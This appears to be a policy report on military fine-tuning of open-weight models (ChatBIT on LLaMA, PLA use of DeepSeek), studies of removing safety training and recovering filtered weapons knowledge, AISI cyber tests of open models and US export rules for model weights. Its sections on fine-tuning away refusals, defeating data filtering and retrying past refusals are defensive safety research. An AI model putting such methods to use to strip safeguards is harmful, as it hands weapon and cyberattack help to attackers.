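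Western machines, including those of the British digger maker JCB, have continued to reach Russia as parallel imports, which traders bring in without the manufacturer's consent. *Price Fluctuations and Challenges of Chinese Construction Machinery in the Russian Market* (2025), by the machinery seller Fair Trade Machinery, names JCB, Case and New Holland among the brands whose used wheeled excavators attracted attention in Russia. Prices peaked between late 2022 and mid-2023, when equipment from brands that had left Russia cost on average 70 per cent more than before. The seller has a commercial interest in the subject, so this figure is only a rough guide.

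### Parts and servicing

A ban on parts can also affect machines already in the country, as the Marines' trouble with fan belts in Fallujah suggests. The American rules require a licence for parts and attachments designed or modified for a listed machine, whatever the part's own customs code. Screws and similar hardware are exempt, as in the "specially designed" test.

The EU's list of February 2023 is more explicit, and includes buckets, other parts for earthmoving machines, diesel engines, fuel pumps, and oil and air filters. The ban also covers technical assistance, so a European dealer cannot lawfully send a mechanic either.

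It is unclear whether this has kept many machines idle. Nearly three-quarters of the used crawler excavators on sale in September 2025 were still not Chinese. Some were presumably Russian, but many must have been older imports that need parts from their original makers or copies of those parts. Trade in such parts was already shifting in 2022. OEC, a trade-data website, has a category called "Excavation Machinery" that most likely consists of parts rather than whole excavators. Russia imported $1.14 billion worth in 2022, and imports grew fastest from China (by $204 million), Indonesia ($37.7 million) and Turkey ($23.6 million). These figures do not separate genuine Western parts shipped through these countries from parts made there, though the difference may not matter much to Russian mechanics.

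Restricting parts is probably more effective than restricting whole machines when a model is new or unusual, because only its maker supplies the parts. But filters and pumps for a common excavator are easy to copy, and easier to smuggle than the machine.

### Substitutes and higher prices

The ban could be judged a failure, because Russia bought Chinese machines instead, or a partial success, because Russia had to pay more for worse ones.

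The figures support the first reading better, at least for digging trenches. Chinese excavators arrived in large numbers while Russia was fortifying its lines, and by September 2025 buyers had a wide choice. CTT Expo found that prices of both imported and Russian crawler excavators had fallen over the previous year. A stronger rouble and perhaps weaker demand help to explain this, but prices do not usually fall when machines are scarce.

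There is also evidence of higher costs, but it is narrower. The 70 per cent rise applied to brands that had left, and prices were already peaking in late 2022, before the United States and the EU listed the main machine types. Manufacturers' own decisions to leave therefore probably account for much of the rise. Parallel imports remained expensive in early 2025 while Chinese machines became cheaper, so a Russian company still paid extra for a Western excavator but little or nothing extra for a Chinese one.

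None of these figures measures how well Chinese excavators perform or how long they last. The Atlantic Council judged Chinese ball bearings to be worse than Western ones but good enough for tanks that mostly sat in defensive positions. Chinese excavators may likewise be good enough for an army, which can accept a machine that wears out in three years if it needs a trench this month. A Siberian mine that runs a very large bulldozer around the clock would suffer more from a poor substitute, so the bans may have done more damage to mining than to the army. Hurting Russian industry was one of their stated aims.

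The ban was also a poor test of whether withholding the base machine can stop an army from building fortifications. The EU's grace period ended on 27 March 2023, about two months before Ukraine attacked lines that Russia had been building since the previous autumn. An earlier ban would still have left Russia with the machines it already had. An army needs only a small part of a country's excavators and can take them from building sites, so civilians would run short long before the army did.

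The Atlantic Council report concluded that existing American and European law gave no direct power over most of the Chinese trade. Western governments would have needed new legal tools or Beijing's agreement to restrict the exports.

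## Military fine-tuning of Llama and later open models

Chinese military researchers could download an American language model, whereas Russia had to find Chinese manufacturers that would sell it excavators. Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters, 1 November 2024) that six researchers had turned Meta's open-weight model Llama into a military model called ChatBIT. The case is now dated, because Meta released its last Llama models in April 2025 and the Chinese military's recent purchasing notices mostly name Chinese models.

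### ChatBIT

The team's own paper is *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Two of its six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four at universities in Beijing. The team wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material such as news reports and is unrelated to open-source software. Existing language models made up too many facts for analysts to rely on.

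ChatBIT's base model was LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, but they also date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first generation. Llama 2 came out that July, so the base was more likely the first generation. Meta had offered those weights only to researchers it approved, but someone posted them on a file-sharing network within about a week. Nobody has reported how the ChatBIT team got its copy.

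The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online for the fine-tuning. It probably used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites the paper when describing that method. In LoRA the original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

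$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. Many of the tables in LLaMA-13B measure 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers. If $B$ is 8 columns wide and $A$ is 8 rows high, they hold about 82,000 numbers between them, or 0.3 per cent as many. Training so few numbers takes far less hardware. The result can be a small separate file that is useless without the base model, much like an armour kit without a tractor.

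The paper compares ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. On military questions, ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on a measure called BLEU and between 1.59 and 3.21 points higher on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measure how closely the wording of a model's answer matches a reference answer. ROUGE-2, for example, can be calculated as the share of two-word sequences in the reference answer that also occur in the model's answer. An answer that gets a missile's range wrong but otherwise matches the reference therefore scores only slightly lower. ChatBIT had presumably learned from its training dialogues to phrase answers in the expected way, so these gains are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that it was more accurate and reliable.

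Cheung gives two better examples from the paper. ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong, and it explained a technical measure of combat effectiveness in more depth. The fine-tuning may therefore have added some knowledge, although the paper's authors chose the examples.

Reuters also reported that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to Cheung, the 90 per cent figure comes from a claim about Vicuna, so it does not measure ChatBIT's performance.

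Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) used in ordinary training. She was right to doubt how much new capability the dialogues could add, but the comparison is a little unfair because fine-tuning sets are always much smaller. Meta itself began fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 with 27,540 written examples, then used more than a million human judgements in a further stage.

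The researchers wanted ChatBIT to answer intelligence questions and supply information for operational decisions. They planned to explore using it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether it had entered service. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to questions.

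### A ban that Meta could not enforce

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first Llama models, allowed only non-commercial research and banned use for "military purposes". The ban also covered derivative models and data the models produced. Meta allowed companies to use Llama 2 commercially, but its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses under a heading about activities that risk death or injury. The same heading covers operating heavy machinery, so a quarry that let Llama 2 drive an unarmoured D9 would probably break the policy.

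If ChatBIT's base was the first LLaMA, the team broke the licence, which then ended automatically, but this did not delete the team's copy of the model. The agreement sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California, and a judgment there would be very hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute. Meta also could not switch the model off. After the 2023 leak, it had got Hugging Face to take down copies, but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded. A copy of Llama keeps working without anything more from Meta, unlike a D9 bulldozer, which eventually needs replacement parts such as fan belts.

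A company also has to discover a breach before it can respond. The ChatBIT team had published its work in a journal, but a secret project would have been much harder to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and considers such derivative models far harder to trace than equipment. The committees were worried about Chinese models in American products, but American models adapted in China are just as hard to trace.

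Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The terms did prohibit such use, but they gave Meta no means of stopping it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

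A few days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed the US military to use Llama in ways its terms forbade. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama would be available to US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, a contractor, was already fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) called the timing slightly awkward, but Meta had probably been preparing the announcement before the ChatBIT story appeared, since it named 14 partner companies.

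Meta extended its permission for military use of Llama to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions. Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still bans military use in general, so these permissions are exceptions for approved users.

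Meta permits one army to use Llama for military work and forbids another, much as a government grants or refuses export licences. A government can keep goods from a buyer by refusing a licence, but Meta's refusal only makes military use unlawful for someone who can already get the model file.

### Chinese models in the Chinese military

Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records for a report that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Only one mentioned Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found requests for DeepSeek-based tools in dozens of procurement documents over six months. This is a small number for a platform that posts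 about 25,000 notices a day.

The Chinese military was interested in Chinese models before DeepSeek became famous. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the House committees' report, describes an October 2024 notice, issued the month before the ChatBIT story. In it, the military requested GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, to run on a military office network where users could adapt them. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice environment for computer attack and defence, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

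Procurement notices are evidence of what an army wants. The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 as a guide to priorities and ambitions. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, went slightly further, judging that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, and that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for it.

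Some notices may not involve fine-tuning. The GLM notice provided for local adaptation, but an army can also install a capable general model on a closed network and supply documents with each question. A rule against military fine-tuning would not cover this use, just as a rule on armour kits does not cover an unarmoured bulldozer.

Research papers contain bolder claims, some of which simple arithmetic shows to be implausible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, too little for any real assessment. The system would have had about five milliseconds per scenario, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the calculation. Reuters could not verify the claim.

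A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had helped develop two Chinese naval fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. In February 2025, the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that performs support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered the vehicle, but it is unclear what the model does in it. A large language model would be a slow and unreliable way to steer at that speed, so it may handle planning or spoken orders.

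### The United States, South Korea and France

Most of the public evidence about American use of Llama comes from Meta. Clegg announced that Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for national-security teams but did not name the teams or give results. Kaplan described a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs.

In South Korea, *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence model built with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The researchers first continued a model's general training on public American military doctrine and government documents. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from doctrine and ten years of defence news, and finally trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. In France, *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes adapting the French open-weight model Mistral-7B to defence. The adapted versions improved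 on defence knowledge and tasks, while their general abilities stayed about the same or improved.

| Project | Base model | Type of evidence | Confirmed military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, China, 2024 | LLaMA-13B | Research paper | None |
| PLA tenders, 2025 | Mostly DeepSeek | Procurement notices | None from the notices alone |
| Cyber range, China, 2026 | DeepSeek | Procurement notice | None |
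| Shenyang aircraft design, China, 2025 | DeepSeek | Engineer's statement | Research use, according to the engineer |
| Norinco P60, China, 2025 | DeepSeek | Public unveiling | None |
| Scale AI's work, United States, 2024 | Llama | Meta's announcement | None beyond Meta's account |
| Army repairs, United States, 2025 | Llama | Meta's announcement | Pilot project, according to Meta |
| Defence adaptation, France, 2025 | Mistral-7B | Research paper | None |

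### What fine-tuning could not supply

In these projects, fine-tuning on public text gave the models military vocabulary, some background knowledge and practice at particular tasks. The Korean team used documents that the US government publishes, and the ChatBIT team collected its dialogues online, so a government could hardly have withheld the training data from either team.

Cheung describes Chinese efforts to build training sets from classified documents, live operational data and feedback from military personnel. Kaplan likewise presents fine-tuning on a government's own secret data as an advantage of Llama. Only the army or government concerned has such data, so it is the hardest input for outsiders to copy and for foreign governments to control.

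A fine-tuned model also has to work with other software and equipment. In one simulation described by Cheung, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC had Llama 2 choose the settings for jamming enemy radar, while separate software agents, trained by trial and error, adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. The combination raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 per cent. The system needed a simulator to train those agents, and a real aircraft would also need sensors and a jammer.

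The costs of using an open-weight model are in the computers, the integration and the staff. DeepSeek's weights cost nothing to download, but Shanxi 100 Trust, a private Chinese company, has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi for AI hardware. With the American D9s, by contrast, the tractor made up about four-fifths of the price. Foreign governments also have some influence over hardware. Reuters found 35 patent applications from Chinese military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States has banned from export to China since September 2022. Another 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had bought the Nvidia chips before the ban.

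Testing may be harder than fine-tuning. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a PLA artillery academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. V3, which Cheung and Lau call a more compact alternative, is the same size, because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model. By their account, V3 reasoned less well than R1 and sometimes produced dangerous tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. Other Chinese defence institutes complained of varying delays and of tests on samples too small to support firm conclusions. Commanders who rely on such a system need training to know when to overrule it, as American D9 crews needed training before Fallujah. Organisations may also be slow to absorb a new model. Cheung and Lau report that local Chinese police bureaus mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

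### Whether Llama made the difference

ChatBIT does not establish Cheung's 2024 conclusion that adapted versions of Llama were improving China's defence capabilities. It outperformed Vicuna, which was also built on Llama, so the comparison measures the effect of different fine-tuning and does not test the value of Llama itself. A fair test would fine-tune a Chinese model on the same 100,000 dialogues as ChatBIT and compare the results.

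Chinese researchers already had alternatives to Llama. In a 2023 review of large models, Liu Xuebo and colleagues listed the Chinese models GLM-130B and ChatGLM2 beside Llama 2 as leading open models. LLaMA-13B may have been more convenient, since GLM-130B has ten times as many weights and needs far more hardware. But Llama's training data included too little Chinese text and military material, according to the Chinese researchers Cheung cites. Without Llama, the ChatBIT team would probably have built something similar on a Chinese base model, perhaps with more effort or somewhat worse results.

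The case for Llama's importance has weakened since then, as the PLA's requests for GLM and DeepSeek show. Chinese open-weight models have also improved a great deal. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An army with access to such a model has little reason to want an old version of Llama.

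Llama may still have helped indirectly by giving Chinese developers a working design to study, but that contribution is hard to measure. There is better evidence that American-designed chips helped. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that DeepSeek and other developers used such chips to train many of the models the PLA wants.

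Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that the researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as training examples for Chinese systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This method, called distillation, needs only a model's output, so a developer that keeps its weights secret can still end up supplying training data to a foreign army.

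## Tests of fine-tuning open models for weapon-making

ChatBIT's makers wanted a model that was better at analysing intelligence. Other researchers have studied fine-tuning models to help make weapons, and they have to measure the danger without creating it. In 2023 several teams showed that anyone with a model's weights could cheaply undo its safety training. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these results, including one in which undoing the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model took less than $200 of computing.

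A model that no longer refuses requests may still lack the knowledge to help. Researchers have therefore recently tested how much dangerous skill further training can add, and whether a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily put it back.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little help if an attacker can remove the refusals.

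The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One round of training cut refusals to nearly zero and left general ability intact. The team then trained one version to do biology tasks using a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

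The team tested the biology version with four sets of questions on practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. For the cyber version, the team used five simulated computer networks and professional-level contests that it had kept out of the training. It compared both versions with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

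The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It scored higher than human experts on the long written answers but lower at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the lack of refusals and the browser, so the training probably added only modestly to the model's biological skill.

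The cyber version improved so little on the professional contests that the difference could be due to chance. No model completed a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used these results to help answer two questions before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one other open model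 already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

The first answer relied heavily on o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. But the tuned model came close to o3 on several tests, and a month earlier OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The tuned model may therefore have been only narrowly below High.

If anything, the second answer overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the rival open models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with comparing each release with the last. A series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large step.

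*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open model with reported worst-case fine-tuning tests before release. That may change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), produced by Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and one other organisation, calls these tests a necessary step before an open release.

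### Deep Ignorance

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, tried to keep it out. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which software had removed documents about biology with possible weapons uses. The strictest filter removed 8 to 10 per cent of the documents, including many harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

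The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and some also failed when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia text. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge from that text.

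The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging, but the models were small and performed well below the best models of their size, so a loss that affects only advanced work might not have shown up.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such passages could also read them without a model's help. This is a fair point about a single fact, but less so about a long project in which the model also explains, plans and corrects mistakes.

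Ten thousand steps is more than earlier defences withstood, but it is not much for an attacker to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that such an attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

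They see the scarcity of good training data as a more promising barrier. They used test questions and documents that other researchers had designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and these cost more than $200,000 to produce. A dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. Of the possible counterparts to a bulldozer's conversion kit, expert data therefore looks much harder to get than computing power, at least for a small model.

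OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training text, with little visible effect. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology collections had not been halved. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn most of the subject from half of a large collection, whereas O'Brien's team removed nearly all of the relevant text. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly, concluding that the effect of filtering seems to last when a whole scientific field is removed but not when only a narrow topic is.

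Anthropic's results fall between the two. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved its useful abilities.

### Safeguards tested in 2026

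Developers' claims about their own defences need outside checks. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardised attacks on safeguards, cites evidence that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last several hundred when other researchers attack them.

Data filtering has held up better than most defences, and some evidence suggests it works better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the results, filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights.

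Maiwald's team, which included several AISI researchers, tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists use them to predict how a change to a protein will affect what it does. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and predictions for some other families barely changed.

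Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, at most about $80. The attacker also needs the missing data, much of which is public in this field. An earlier benchmark, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover filtered knowledge in some cases.

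In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and added steps during training to increase its error on the unwanted subject. They tested this on a model of 1 billion weights, with medicine standing in for weapons knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

This is the strongest 2026 result for durability, but the model was small and the subject harmless. If the method also made an attack on a Deep Ignorance model take 20 times as long, the computing cost would rise from $50 to $1,000, which would stop few serious attackers. Finding 20 times as much good text on a secret subject could be a much bigger obstacle, unless repeating the same text works nearly as well.

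None of these prices applies directly to the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Tse and colleagues expect fine-tuning at that scale to remain limited to well-resourced groups. But if one such group published its altered version, others could use it without doing any training.

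### What open models could do by 2026

The cyber results from August 2025 are out of date. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The two bodies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

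Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no defenders and was built to be breakable. Even so, a year earlier no model in OpenAI's study had completed a simulated network without hints, not even one trained specially for the purpose. Kimi K3 had no such training. Because the networks differed, the two results show a clear improvement but not its exact size.

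AISI also measured the gap in time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. These figures also became outdated quickly, since by September Zhipu's newest model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools.

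OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 and three rival open models was useful for its own release decision but reveals little about the danger from open models now, because an attacker choosing a base model in late 2026 would have no reason to start with gpt-oss. The study also stated that every model its team had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity, but this describes only 2025.

Safeguards have not kept pace with the models' capabilities. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused AISI's requests only occasionally, and AISI overcame those refusals by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the institutes released their first results.

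The evidence on biology and other weapons is thinner, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its cyber tests. For *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the roughly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Fifteen models did so at least once on a request about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. That category includes ordinary explosives, so the figure does not mean that 15 models could help with a pathogen.

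Two of the models were versions with the safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that safeguards a skilled attacker can remove may still deter a casual one. But versions without the safeguards are available on the same public sites as the originals, so a casual attacker may only need to download one.

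### What a score can and cannot establish

Most biology tests consist of questions, partly because asking a model's user to build a weapon would be unethical. Some of the questions are poor measures even of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of biological weapons knowledge, where random guessing would score 25. They removed the questions that a model could guess this way, but many published scores come from the full test.

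Even a high score on better questions does not measure most of what making a weapon requires, including obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work, noticing when something has gone wrong and avoiding being caught. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless substitutes for steps that might hold an attacker back. Experiments in which novices attempt real laboratory tasks are closer to what a weapon-maker would have to do. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's December 2025 trends report found that AI was putting dangerous laboratory work within novices' reach. That finding concerns AI models in general and does not establish that fine-tuning an open model gives novices any further help.

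A low score is limited evidence of safety, because testers find only the best result among the methods they try, and the true maximum may be higher. OpenAI's team had excellent training methods, but it admitted that its training data were small and incomplete and its software tools fairly simple. It also did not try further training on the biology documents that had been filtered out. A state weapons programme could use classified data and its own laboratory results.

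Spending after training also affects test results, because AISI has found that AI agents show more ability when given more computing power during a test. In July 2026 it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

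$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Kimi K3's one success in ten suggests that $p$ is about 0.1, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. At that rate, 22 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one complete attack. By AISI's estimate, an attempt of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with V4-Pro, so 22 attempts with a cheap open model are affordable. But failed attempts on a live network may alert the defenders, and a failed attempt in biology can use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

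The result of a pre-release test also has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the model, even as attackers get better data, training methods and tools. The attacker OpenAI imagined in 2025 needed real expertise in machine learning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that restoring filtered abilities used to take time and skill, and that AI agents that write and run code are changing how much skill is needed. If OpenAI repeated its study with such agents, it might find gpt-oss more dangerous, but it could no longer withdraw the model.

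## US export rules for model weights, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI decided for itself whether gpt-oss was safe enough to publish. US export rules did not require a licence for the release, and would not have required one for a more dangerous model, because they largely exclude published software and technology. When the government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s, it learned how hard it is to control software that people can copy.

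### Encryption and published information

At the time, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon. Officials wanted to stop adversaries from communicating in secret. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the controls failed. Academics published the methods, programmers shared the code, industry pressed for change, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

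Some of the decisions were hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department ruled that Philip Karn, an engineer, could freely export the book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs, but needed a licence to export a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge sided with the government in 1996.

When Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student, he wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the court that later heard the Corrie case, held that his source code was speech. It treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The court then cancelled the panel's ruling by agreeing to rehear the case before more judges,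 but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the question of the licensing rules back to a lower court. Neither case settled whether the government may require a licence to publish software.

From January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online without a licence after telling the government where to find it. The regulations were already looser for most other software and technology. They largely exclude anything "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a website. Weights that anyone can download and share fit this definition well. The first LLaMA fits it less well, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved.

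The exclusion is a regulation, so officials can narrow it. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security did so for certain files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun, and posting those files online may now require a licence. Officials could conceivably make a similar exception for some model weights, but it would probably be challenged in court. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This distinction is plausible, since programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. But Mark and Scher also regard a restriction on releasing an open model as a prior restraint, which the government would find hard to justify.

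### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put model weights on the control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computational operations. The bureau chose to control weights because outsiders can often find or reconstruct the rest of a model, whereas producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

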